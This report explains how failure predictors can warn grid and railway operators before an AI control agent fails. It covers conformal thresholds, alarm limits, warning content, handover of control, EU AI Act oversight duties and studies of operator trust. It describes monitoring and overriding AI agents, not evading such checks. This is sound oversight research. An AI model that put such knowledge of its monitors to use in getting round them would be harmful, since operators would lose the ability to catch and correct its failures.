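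### What conformal guarantees promise

Conformal prediction, which puts a margin of error around a forecast, can also set the warning threshold. Luo and colleagues use it to limit the share of dangerous situations that occur without a warning. If the permitted share is ε, they need only about 1/ε examples of such situations.

Suppose a developer has 19 failures that were not used in training. For each one, the developer finds the highest risk that the predictor gave in the required period before the failure, then sets the warning threshold at the lowest of these 19 values. If a new failure comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 failures is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the new one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of falling below the threshold and occurring without a warning.

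The rule of three requires about 60 cases to support a claim of 5%, but the conformal guarantee needs only 19 because it is an average over all the sets of 19 failures that the developer might have collected. With an unlucky set, the threshold is too high and misses more than 5% of future failures. The chance of this is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. With 59 failures, it falls below 5%, in agreement with the rule of three.

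*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the stricter guarantee, which also limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set. That guarantee requires independent cases from the same distribution. The weaker guarantee requires only that the old cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order.

Neither guarantee limits false warnings. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their tests, but these rates depend on how well the underlying model detects danger.

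Developers can instead use conformal prediction to limit false warnings. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes setting the threshold from the highest risk score in each successful run. With week-long runs and a permitted rate of 5%, on average no more than one successful week in 20 would contain a false warning. That would be a great improvement on 37 false warnings a day, but the guarantee does not limit missed failures.

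The robot study also describes thresholds that change during a run. These suit a task with a beginning and an end, but a grid runs continuously, so its threshold would have to be constant or depend on something like the hour of the day.

All these guarantees stop holding when new cases differ from the calibration data, for example after a change to the grid or an unfamiliar kind of outage. Retraining the agent has the same effect, because it changes which states occur. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* allows for a similar shift, in which updated safety margins change how the agents behave and therefore change the scores. Most developers would instead have to collect new runs and calibrate again. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions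 and measures performance under other conditions directly.

The guarantee of Luo and colleagues, even when it holds, applies to each dangerous situation separately, so several misses may still occur together. They argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation between misses in two sets of driving data. A grid control room is more like the fleet company than the driver, because a single storm can put several lines at risk in one night.

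## Setting the warning threshold and giving operators what they need

A failure predictor produces a probability, so the company running the control room has to choose how high that probability must be before the operator gets a warning. The company also has to decide what the warning contains and who controls the grid or the traffic while the operator works out what to do.

### Weighing false warnings against missed failures

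Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails, C the cost of a false warning (mostly the operator's time), and B the net benefit of warning about a real failure. On average a warning gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worth giving when

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 50 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At exactly that risk, the operator receives 50 false warnings for every correct one, and the benefit of the correct warning equals the combined harm of the false ones. The 1/7 threshold in the 2023 competition's training reward follows the same formula, with B = 12 and C = 2.

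B depends on whether the operator can still prevent the failure. Suppose a failure causes a loss L, a warned operator prevents it with probability *q*, and responding causes a loss C whether or not the warning is right. Then B = qL − C, and the threshold is C/(qL). With L = 102 and q = 50%, it is again about 2%. If the warning comes so late that q is only 5%, the threshold rises to about 20%. A late warning should therefore require a higher predicted probability of failure, unless the operator has a fast remedy such as disconnecting some consumers.

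The formula works only with calibrated probabilities, so developers have to correct the predictor's raw output before they apply a 2% threshold to it.

For a conditional warning, *p* is the probability that the line trips multiplied by the probability that the agent then fails. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* notes that the probability of an event is usually estimated from statistical studies of past events. In the earlier example, the agent was certain to fail without one line, but the chance of losing that line was 0.2%, so *p* is also 0.2%, well below the threshold. In a severe storm, if the line has a 20% chance of tripping and the agent has a 70% chance of then failing, *p* is 14%.

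Operators want to know about the first case too, because the N-1 rule applies however unlikely the outage is. A company could keep an on-screen list of all outages the agent cannot handle and interrupt the operator only when the combined risk passes the threshold.

### How limited attention raises the threshold

The formula treats each warning separately, but an operator studying one warning has less time for the next. Suppose a 2% threshold produces 12 warnings in a shift and the operator can study only two. The operator should get the two with the highest risk. If those are the only ones above 10%, the threshold for that shift should be 10%.

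This amounts to adding a cost λ to every warning, correct or not, for the attention it takes from others:

p > (C + λ) / (B + C)

With B = 50 and C = 1, a threshold of 10% implies that λ is 4.1, about four times the direct loss from a false warning. Instead of estimating λ in advance, developers can run the predictor through simulated shifts and raise the threshold until operators have time to handle the warnings.

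The right threshold changes from hour to hour. On a quiet night, λ may be close to zero and the threshold can return to 2%. The attention budget in the 2021 competition, by contrast, fell by the same amount with every alarm. However, a threshold that rises with workload hides the most warnings during storms, when real failures are most likely. Software should therefore combine related warnings first and raise the threshold only if too many remain.

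### Grades, groups and minimum intervals

Graded warnings avoid an all-or-nothing choice. Mirshekali and colleagues grade their overload alarms green, yellow or red, depending on how significant the predicted overload is. They tested the method on hourly data from only two Danish transformers and call it a proof of concept.

For agent failures, time matters as much as probability. Mussi and colleagues use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. If a line will trip at 18:20 and a switching action takes five minutes, that moment is 18:15. For a redispatch that takes half an hour, it is 17:50. A control room could use these grades:

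| Grade | Condition | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Risk above 2% | Reads it when convenient |
| Warning | Risk above 10% | Studies the options |
| Urgent | Risk above 10%, and the last time to decide is less than 10 minutes away | Chooses a remedy now |

Only the last two grades should make a sound. The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action, so a notice, which requires none, should be silent. The top grade also has to be rare. *Alarm management by numbers*, a guide from the control-system maker Emerson, gives typical targets of about 80% low-priority, 15% medium-priority and 5% high-priority alarms.

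Grouping combines warnings that share a cause and a remedy. If one storm threatens 11 lines and the same redispatch would protect against the loss of any of them, the operator needs one message that names them all. Grouping by location alone is risky because two neighbouring lines may need different remedies, and the message might mention only one of those remedies.

A minimum interval between warnings stops the software from repeating one that the operator has already read. The interval should not apply when the risk moves up a grade, the deadline moves closer or a different line is in danger.

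Setting a lower threshold for ending a warning than for starting one can also reduce repeated warnings. Suppose the predicted risk at successive steps is 9%, 11%, 9%, 12%, 8% and 11%. With a single threshold of 10%, the operator gets three warnings in half an hour. If the warning starts above 10% and ends only below 5%, the operator gets one. Alarm engineers call the gap between the two thresholds a deadband, and the international alarm standard, IEC (2022), has a section on it.

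### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual alarm limits come from three documents: EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024); the American standard ISA-18.2; and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. ISA-18.2 covers the process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants (Siemens, *Setting a new standard in alarm management*, 2021), so its figures are only a rough guide for grid and railway control rooms.

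According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, all three documents say that one operator can manage at most 12 new alarms an hour over the long term. The number comes largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The table compares the guidance with warning rates from earlier sections. The Energy Institute figures come from the institute's *Alarm handling* (2011).

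| | Alarms or warnings a day |
|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation, in the Energy Institute's summary | 144 |
| Long-term maximum in all three documents | 288 |
| Average in the power industry, in the Energy Institute's summary | 2,000 |
| Illustrative predictor, every step counted (false warnings only) | 37 |
| The same predictor with consecutive warnings grouped | 6 |
| Winning agent of the 2021 competition | 0.63 |

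The limit of 144 alarms a day covers all systems together, so 37 failure warnings a day would use about a quarter of it, and many control rooms have no capacity for more alarms. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports that only about a third of 37 operator consoles surveyed in refineries and petrochemical plants kept to EEMUA's recommended alarm rate in normal operation.

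An agent-failure warning also takes far longer to deal with than an ordinary alarm. If each needs the 35 minutes of study that the 2021 competition assumed, 37 warnings a day would take almost 22 hours. Six a day would take three and a half hours, and the winning agent's 0.63 a day would take about 22 minutes. Companies should therefore limit the total time operators spend on warnings as well as the number of warnings.

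Peaks in the alarm rate are a separate problem. In IChemE's example, an alarm flood starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. A predictor that checks all 186 lines of the 118-substation grid could cause a flood by itself if it gave separate warnings for 11 of them within ten minutes. A new warning may also be hard to notice once a disturbance has started. The Energy Institute's figures for the power industry include peaks of 350 alarms in ten minutes, against a recommended maximum of 10. Another reason to predict failures early is that the warning can then reach the operator before the flood begins.

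### What a warning needs to contain

An operator who reads only "agent failure likely" has to investigate from scratch. A usable warning includes the answers to six questions, as in these two invented examples. The grid warning appears at 17:10 and the railway warning at 10:20.

| | Power grid | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the network? | Line A and the Harbour district | Single track between West and East |
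| How soon? | Storm reaches line A at about 18:00; Harbour could lose supply 10 minutes after a trip | Deadlock becomes unavoidable at 10:30 |
| Under what condition? | If line A trips | If the agent keeps to its current plan |
| How sure? | 20% chance of a trip; the agent then failed in 14 of 20 simulations; overall risk 14% | Deadlock in 17 of 20 simulations |
| Why? | Line B would overload, and the agent's usual remedy needs a substation that is under maintenance | Eastbound trains fill both tracks at West, and westbound train 412 is about to take the last free track at East |
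| What can still be done? | Redispatch by 17:30: line B at 0.90 after a trip, but costly. Or switch at substation C by 17:55: no fuel cost, but line B at 0.97 | Hold train 412 at Junction, its last stop before East; decide by 10:27 to leave time for a telephone call; train 412 about 25 minutes late |

The deadlines matter more than the predicted time of failure. An operator who read only that Harbour could lose supply at 18:10 might spend 35 minutes on a study and finish at 17:45, too late for the redispatch.

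The grid warning lists the chance of a trip separately from the chance that the agent then fails, because the operator may have better information about the trip. If the storm has changed course, the operator can lower the 20% chance of a trip and ignore the warning without doubting the predictor. Counts such as "14 of 20" also show that the estimate comes from few simulations.

The reason lets the operator check the warning against the real network. For example, if the maintenance at the substation has finished early, the agent's usual remedy may be available after all. This check works only if the reason comes from the calculation that triggered the warning.

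Operators see an advantage and a drawback for each grid remedy. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the same principle in GridOptions, the TenneT tool, which gives operators evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both overreliance and underreliance on the software.

### How the InteractiveAI interface presents risks

InteractiveAI is the operator's screen in the AI4REALNET project's open-source platform. Bessa shows its four main elements: a live view of the network that the operator can enlarge, a history of events and time steps, notifications about risks and events, and AI suggestions that the operator can adopt. The platform's alarm functions include failure prediction, uncertainty estimates and a dashboard for explanations.

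Having all this on one screen helps because, according to Bessa, control rooms are fragmented workplaces where operators must follow many applications on several screens. A warning in a separate window, like the advice of DB InfraGO's assistant, would add to their workload.

The layout has room for most of what a usable warning needs. The live view can show where the danger is, a notification can give the time and condition, and the suggestions can list remedies. Bessa does not say whether notifications include a probability or a deadline for each remedy. InteractiveAI is a research tool rather than a finished control-room product, and its stated purpose is to support experiments with two-way communication between assistants and operators.

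### Handing over control

After issuing a warning, the agent has to keep running the grid until the operator takes over, because lines can overload while the operator is reading. During this time, it should avoid actions that reduce the operator's options. For example, it should not switch any substation that a proposed remedy needs, because the operator would then have to wait before switching it again.

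Acknowledging a warning should mean only that the operator has read it. Taking over should require a separate command, and the screen should show who controls each region. Without this, an operator who wrongly believes they have control might join two busbars at 17:30, and the agent might split them again at 17:35. After the operator takes over, the agent should stop acting in that region but can keep simulating options. Returning control should require another command, so that the agent does not resume in the middle of the operator's plan.

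Mussi and colleagues report that when a problem concerns more than one control centre or team, grid companies name a lead operator in advance, for example by geographical responsibility. The warning should go to that person first. Mussi and colleagues also describe a highly automated form of railway control in which supervisors adjust settings such as delay limits but do not decide about individual trains. Such a supervisor would need more time and information to take over than a dispatcher who has already been choosing between plans.

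The operator also needs a safe fallback, a simple plan that works without the agent. On a power grid, switching the agent off is not enough, because the grid still needs someone to relieve overloads. Three fallbacks are available, with different weaknesses:

- **Restoring the normal topology** returns the grid to a configuration that operators know. It can be slow, since restoring six substations, about the average in Lehna and colleagues' changed-topology cluster, takes 25 minutes under Grid2Op's default rule. The normal topology may also be unsafe if a line is out, so the software has to simulate every intermediate step.
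- **Redispatch** does not depend on the agent's switching plan, but it costs money and power stations need time to change their output.
- **Holding trains** is usually safe and buys time on a railway. The trains must stop where others can still pass, since holding one on the last free track could cause the deadlock that the dispatcher wants to prevent.

### If nobody responds

An operator may miss a warning while handling another emergency. The company should decide beforehand what happens then, and set the timing of each step by the deadline for a decision. In the grid example, redispatch must start by 17:30, so software could repeat the warning at 17:15 and alert a supervisor at 17:20.

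The software could start the redispatch itself if the company has authorised it to. The same cost formula applies, using the cost of the remedy. If an unnecessary redispatch costs 5 and a necessary one has a net benefit of 50, the threshold is 5/55, or about 9%, so a risk of 14% justifies starting it. If disconnecting a district costs 40 when unnecessary and has a net benefit of 30 when it prevents a larger blackout, the threshold is 40/70, or 57%, and the software should leave that decision to a person.

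Waiting until 17:55 for the cheaper switching action would save money if the operator responded in the meantime. But if the switching then failed, there would be no time left for the redispatch. For a company that allows no automatic action, an unanswered warning gives no protection, so it should staff the control room so that someone can respond.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The law firm text Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new wording. Electricity and railways follow different routes:

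| | Electricity supply | Railways |
|---|---|---|
| Where the Act lists them | Annex III, point 2 (critical infrastructure) | Annex I, Section B (rail interoperability directive) |
| What can be high-risk | Safety components in managing and operating the supply | Products under the directive, or their safety components, if the product needs a third-party assessment |
| Classification rule applies from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
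| Oversight and accuracy duties | Apply directly from 2 December 2027 | Will come through railway legislation; no date set |

Both routes depend largely on what counts as a safety component. The amended definition covers components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. Software used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

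The European Commission's draft examples for electricity leave it unclear whether a failure predictor is high-risk. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. The page excludes a system that predicts outages and warns the control centre, because the warning is only one of several precautions and the system takes no action itself.

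A predictor that only advises an attentive operator resembles the excluded example. It does so less if the company relies on the predictor to justify leaving the agent unsupervised, and less still if the software can start a fallback. For regulated products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count both supervising another safety system and triggering a safe stop as safety functions. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists similar functions in the draft guidance for infrastructure, and adds that a system falls under this heading only if the company using it is legally a "critical entity". The drafts date from May 2026, before the amendment became law, and such guidelines do not bind courts.

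The agent could be high-risk even if the predictor is not, because a wrong switching action can endanger people or property. The predictor would then be one way to meet the agent's human-oversight duty. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can detect anomalies and unexpected performance, guard against relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. To stop safely, a grid agent needs a tested fallback as well as a stop button. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

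Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no minimum figure. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the accuracy and how it was measured. For a failure predictor, the most useful figures to declare would be the detection rate at each lead time and the number of false warnings per shift.

The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not rail traffic. A railway dispatching agent that only reduces delays may not be a safety component, since the interlocking separately prevents conflicting routes. Even if it is, Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to it directly. According to Regulation 2026/1744, the sector's own laws will eventually contain corresponding requirements, so the oversight duties for railway agents do not start on 2 August 2028.

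The Act exempts research in simulators but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk electricity systems in service before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A grid company that keeps retraining its agent would have to check after each update whether the exemption still applies.

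## How operators respond to warnings, and when they trust them

A warning helps only if the operator acts on it and can run the grid or the traffic without the agent. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains how automation weakens that ability. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But people who only supervise get little practice at controlling the system and lose track of its state, so they are badly prepared to take over. Better automation makes this worse because they practise even less.

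The best agent on the 14-substation test grid would collapse about once every two to three years. If five crews shared the shifts, each would face one collapse every 10 to 15 years, so an operator might see about three in a career.

Mussi and colleagues report that passive supervisors quickly become less vigilant and more tired, and lose skills they do not use. Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler, in *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, compare expertise to a muscle that weakens without exercise. Marot and colleagues add that operators who have stopped following the grid do not know what or where the problem is when they have to intervene. A warning that includes the affected line and the deadline can provide the missing information, but it cannot restore a lost skill.

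### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Psychologists distinguish compliance with an alarm system from reliance on it. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is none. An operator complies with a failure predictor by studying a warning and preparing to take over from the agent, and relies on it by doing other work when it gives no warning. Ideally, compliance would depend on how often warnings are correct, and reliance on how rarely the agent fails without one.

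*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested both responses on 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a button. Three of the groups had a voice alarm. The detection score in the table, d′, measures how well people tell failures from safe readings, and 0 means guessing.

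| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Safe trials with a false alarm | – | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Detection score (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

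Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, but the one with false alarms did more harm. Students who used it took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also detected failures less well than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms without delay. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed, but they controlled the joystick less well.

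The published test statistics imply that the two faulty aids differed by about 1.6 standard deviations in detection and 1.4 in response time. These effects are very large, but the estimates are imprecise because the groups had only seven or eight students each.

False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But their joystick control was worse than with the perfect aid even in silent trials, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may overlook a miss, so false alarms could damage trust in the whole system. Conversely, misses made people less willing to act on alarms in some other experiments.

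Operators in a control room would have more reason to doubt a warning than the students had. In the experiment, 56% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were correct, compared with about 6% for the winning agent of the 2021 grid competition. But a delay of a second hardly matters when a warning comes half an hour ahead. Operators should check the warning, and the danger is that they stop doing so.

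Operators also get less feedback than the students, whose screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. An operator who takes over does not find out whether the agent would have failed unless the company replays the situation and passes on the result.

People also ignore warnings for reasons other than false alarms. In one of the experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. The paper also cites driving simulator studies in which people complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

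People's opinions of a system can also differ from their behaviour. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, earlier research found that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do. A false alarm about a pill is a minor disruption, but a miss can lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) also predicts that people will judge false alarms less harshly than misses, because danger strongly affected the ratings in its first experiment. Operators might therefore approve of a predictor that favours false alarms over misses when they fill in a questionnaire, and still respond slowly to its warnings.

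### What air traffic controllers did with real alerts

Evidence from working professionals is more encouraging. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five control facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts and no slower to respond to them, and their aircraft did not come too close more often.

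The controllers often acted before the alert appeared. They were already following the aircraft, so they could judge an alert against their own view of the traffic. A train dispatcher comparing plans is in a similar position, but a grid operator who has left an agent to work alone is not.

A comparison of five facilities could also miss a moderate effect. A false-alert rate of 47% is low compared with about 94% for the winning grid agent of 2021. The study therefore shows that professionals can tolerate many false alerts while they remain involved, but it does not show that they would tolerate the rates of current failure predictors.

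### The user study at TenneT

The most relevant study for grid operators is *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025). It tested GridOptions, the TenneT tool that proposes switching plans without a learned agent, with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator had a separate session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, and worked through 11 small tasks.

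Three of the eight later did larger tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, and then rated the workload and usability. The researchers chose two of them for excellent results in the small tasks and the third for weaker results.

| Measure | Score from 0 to 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (0 is lowest) | 0.0 | 3 |
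| Match with the designers' expected way of working | 100 | 3 |

Four operators completed every small task without help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The group had little experience with AI tools and was neutral about relying on them, but expected them to be useful. The operators disagreed about how much transparency they needed. They rated the tool lower on how well its parts fit together than on the other positive qualities in the usability ratings.

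The recordings also show that operators identified the hours and lines with congestion before opening the proposed plans and comparing them. They sometimes skipped the last step, viewing the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Designers of failure warnings could likewise show the danger before the remedy, so that operators form their own view of the problem first.

The study covers the tool's whole user group, which is rare, but the group is small. The workload score of zero comes from three people in a test without an emergency. Viebahn also led the work that introduced the tool, so an independent team should repeat the study.

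The main limitation is that the operators never received poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether operators can detect and correct a weaker plan. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether a trust score of 69.2 is too low, too high or about right, because the right level of trust depends on how often the plans are good. The researchers also expect that a high workload could change the results.

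### AI4REALNET trials and evidence from railways

The TenneT study received funding from AI4REALNET. In the other published work with TenneT's operators, Koster and colleagues collected requirements for future tools by asking the operators to think aloud. They did not measure how well the operators performed.

The AI4REALNET evaluation protocol that CORDIS describes also covers operators' trust and workload, but no results from trials with grid or railway staff appear to be public. How operators respond to the project's own failure warnings is therefore unknown.

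There is even less evidence from railways. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, by Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, reviews research on control rooms to draw lessons for railways. It concludes that the design of intelligent decision support systems still lacks coherent frameworks and methods for testing them with users.

Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) uses simulations with people in several roles and considers the effects of automation on traffic controllers as well as train drivers. But it studies software that drives a train under the driver's supervision, rather than an agent that re-routes traffic.

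German dispatchers may soon provide better data. They already accept or reject recommendations from DB InfraGO's assistant, and Railway Gazette reports that the company plans a digital process for this from 2027. If the software records each decision and its outcome, researchers could study far more cases than in a laboratory. They would still have to simulate the rejected plans to find out whether rejecting them was right.

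### Warnings when the agent is unsure

Marot and colleagues argue that an imperfect agent can earn trust by warning the operator when confidence in its actions is low. They divide trust into credibility, reliability and intimacy. Credibility grows when the agent explains its actions. Reliability requires the agent to perform consistently and to signal when it reaches its limits. Intimacy develops over time as warnings prove relevant.

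An agent can attach a confidence figure to every suggestion, or it can interrupt the operator only when confidence is low. Marot and colleagues chose interruption, which they compare to an automated car alerting the driver to take over. This spares the operator from watching the agent constantly, which they think may be physiologically impossible.

Their evidence comes from a competition with a simulated operator, so it cannot show whether people's trust grows in this way. They also conclude that even the two best agents were not yet trustworthy enough, partly because their alarms poorly identified when and where the failure would occur.

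Warnings also don't solve Bainbridge's problem, because an operator who waits for them is still a passive supervisor and will be poorly prepared if the agent fails without warning. Warnings about low confidence therefore work best for operators who have other reasons to follow the grid.

### Evidence for and against several options

GridOptions instead uses an approach called evaluative AI, which shows operators evidence for and against several plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this uses the operator's expertise. An operator may know, for example, that a maintenance crew is working at a substation that one of the plans would switch.

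Mussi and colleagues add that users have to trust simple explanations blindly. If operators can explore alternatives, they can learn where the software works well and where it does not. However, Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how transparency affects people's response times, workload or awareness of the situation.

Comparing options also takes time, which is scarce in an emergency. If all the plans rely on the same wrong wind forecast, the evidence for each will be misleading in the same way. The TenneT study did not compare GridOptions with a version that gave only one recommendation, so it does not show that offering several options leads to better decisions.

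A related idea is supportive AI, which aims to improve the operator's own thinking instead of only offering advice. CORDIS lists a 2025 paper on it, *The Supportive AI Framework*, by Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger. Mussi and colleagues, including Wäfler and Eisenegger, describe software that prompts operators to reflect on a problem or shows them patterns in their own decisions.

When it warns of a failure, such software could ask for the operator's diagnosis before showing its own remedy. It could also show operators, for example, that they had dismissed the last ten warnings about one region and that four of those were correct. Both would help operators learn, but a question during an emergency could take up time they need. A company could therefore use the questions in training and on quiet shifts, and turn them off when a deadline is close.

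### Jobs that keep operators active

Mussi and colleagues also argue for changing the operator's job. If people have to remain responsible, they need an active role, such as a "director" who instructs one or more agents. For example, a director could tell the agents to reduce the load in one region by 20% and let them work out the details. The tasks left to people should also make sense to them as a role, not just be whatever the software cannot do.

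This approach addresses Bainbridge's problem most directly, but it takes up time that automation was supposed to save. Swissgrid's operators hardly used its balancing tool while the tool only made recommendations, partly because using it took too long. A director who sets goals may also get little practice choosing individual switching actions, the skill needed when the agent fails. Mussi and colleagues cite general research on passive supervision to support their proposal, but no trial showing that directors take over more successfully.

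One design by Koster and colleagues combines parts of all three approaches. Several hours ahead, the operator compares plans, fixes the configuration of some substations and asks the software to optimise the rest. After choosing a set of plans, the operator tells the software to keep checking them against new forecasts and to give an alert if their limits are exceeded.

An operator who receives such an alert already knows the plan and its limits, so the alert should be easier to understand than one about a plan that an agent developed alone. Koster and colleagues have not yet tested this. The design is also better suited to problems that operators can foresee hours ahead than to sudden line outages.

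### Measuring whether reliance matches reliability

The aim is for operators to rely on the agent when it can handle the situation and to take over otherwise. An operator who trusts the agent too much may leave it in control until the grid collapses, while one who trusts it too little takes over needlessly and loses the benefit of having it.

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies find that people rely too little on alarm systems and do too much of the task themselves. As a result, a person and an alarm system together often detect problems less well than the system alone.

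A trust questionnaire cannot show whether operators rely on the agent at the right times. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants' trust in an automated adviser correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed its advice, so trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants followed the advice in 74.6% of one group of ordinary trials and in 68% of the trials in which it was wrong, so they were poor at recognising bad advice, whatever their level of trust.

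It is better to record what operators do in simulated situations and then replay each one without them to find out whether the agent would have failed. This gives three counts:

- **Correct takeovers:** the operator takes over in time and the agent would have failed.
- **Needless takeovers:** the operator takes over although the agent would have coped.
- **Missed takeovers:** the agent fails and the operator does not take over, or does so too late.

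Suppose the agent would fail in 20 of 100 situations. The predictor warns the operator in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the 80 safe situations. Four hypothetical operators might respond as follows.

| Operator | Correct | Needless | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes over | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Takes over after every warning | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Takes over after half the warnings, at random | 8 | 8 | 12 |
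| Checks every warning and also watches the grid | 17 | 4 | 3 |

The last operator takes over after 15 of the 16 correct warnings and four of the 16 false ones, and also notices two of the four failures that had no warning. This operator follows not many more warnings than the operator who chooses at random (59% versus 50%), but misses far fewer failures (three versus 12). The share of warnings that operators follow is therefore a poor measure on its own.

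Researchers should also count missed takeovers that followed a warning separately from those that did not. Of the last operator's three misses, one followed a warning, so a clearer message or more training might have helped. The other two came without a warning, which suggests that the predictor was at fault or that the operator relied too much on being warned. Researchers should also count how many correct takeovers saved the grid, because an operator can take over at the right time and still choose the wrong remedy.

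Such a trial needs about 80 failures under each of two conditions, such as two warning designs, to have a good chance of distinguishing a correct-takeover rate of 60% from one of 80%. With eight operators, that means 10 failures per person with each design, or 20 in all, and somewhat more if results from the same person are similar.

If all 20 failures came in one day, the operators would expect trouble and be unusually alert. Researchers could instead spread them over several weeks of ordinary simulator sessions, with long periods in which nothing goes wrong. That would cost more but would also test whether operators stay attentive, which matters most when an agent rarely fails.

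### What practice with failures adds

Simulated failures can give operators practice at taking over, which they rarely get when an agent is reliable. An operator who practises four takeovers a year would complete 40 to 60 in the 10 to 15 years between real ones. Mussi and colleagues argue that operators learn how far to trust an AI system by experiencing its performance and limits directly, and that simulators can make this training more effective.

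General information about a system's errors may not be enough for operators to judge when to trust it. Dixon and colleagues told the students in their study which kind of error to expect and gave them 20 practice trials. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still performed as if they could not trust it when it gave no alarm.

Operator training for agent failures should include at least four kinds of exercise. In the first, a correct warning leaves enough time for a full study. In the second, the warning is false, and the operator practises checking it and leaving the agent in control. In the third, the agent fails without a warning. In the fourth, the agent is off from the start, so that operators keep up their own skills.

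Operators who see a failure in every training session may learn to take over too readily, so most sessions should include long periods in which the agent performs adequately. After each session, a replay can show operators what the agent would have done if they had not intervened, which they rarely find out in the control room.

Developers can base operators' practice exercises on the failed runs they collected to train the predictor. When they retrain the agent, they also need to replace the exercises, or operators will practise for failures that no longer happen and miss the new ones.
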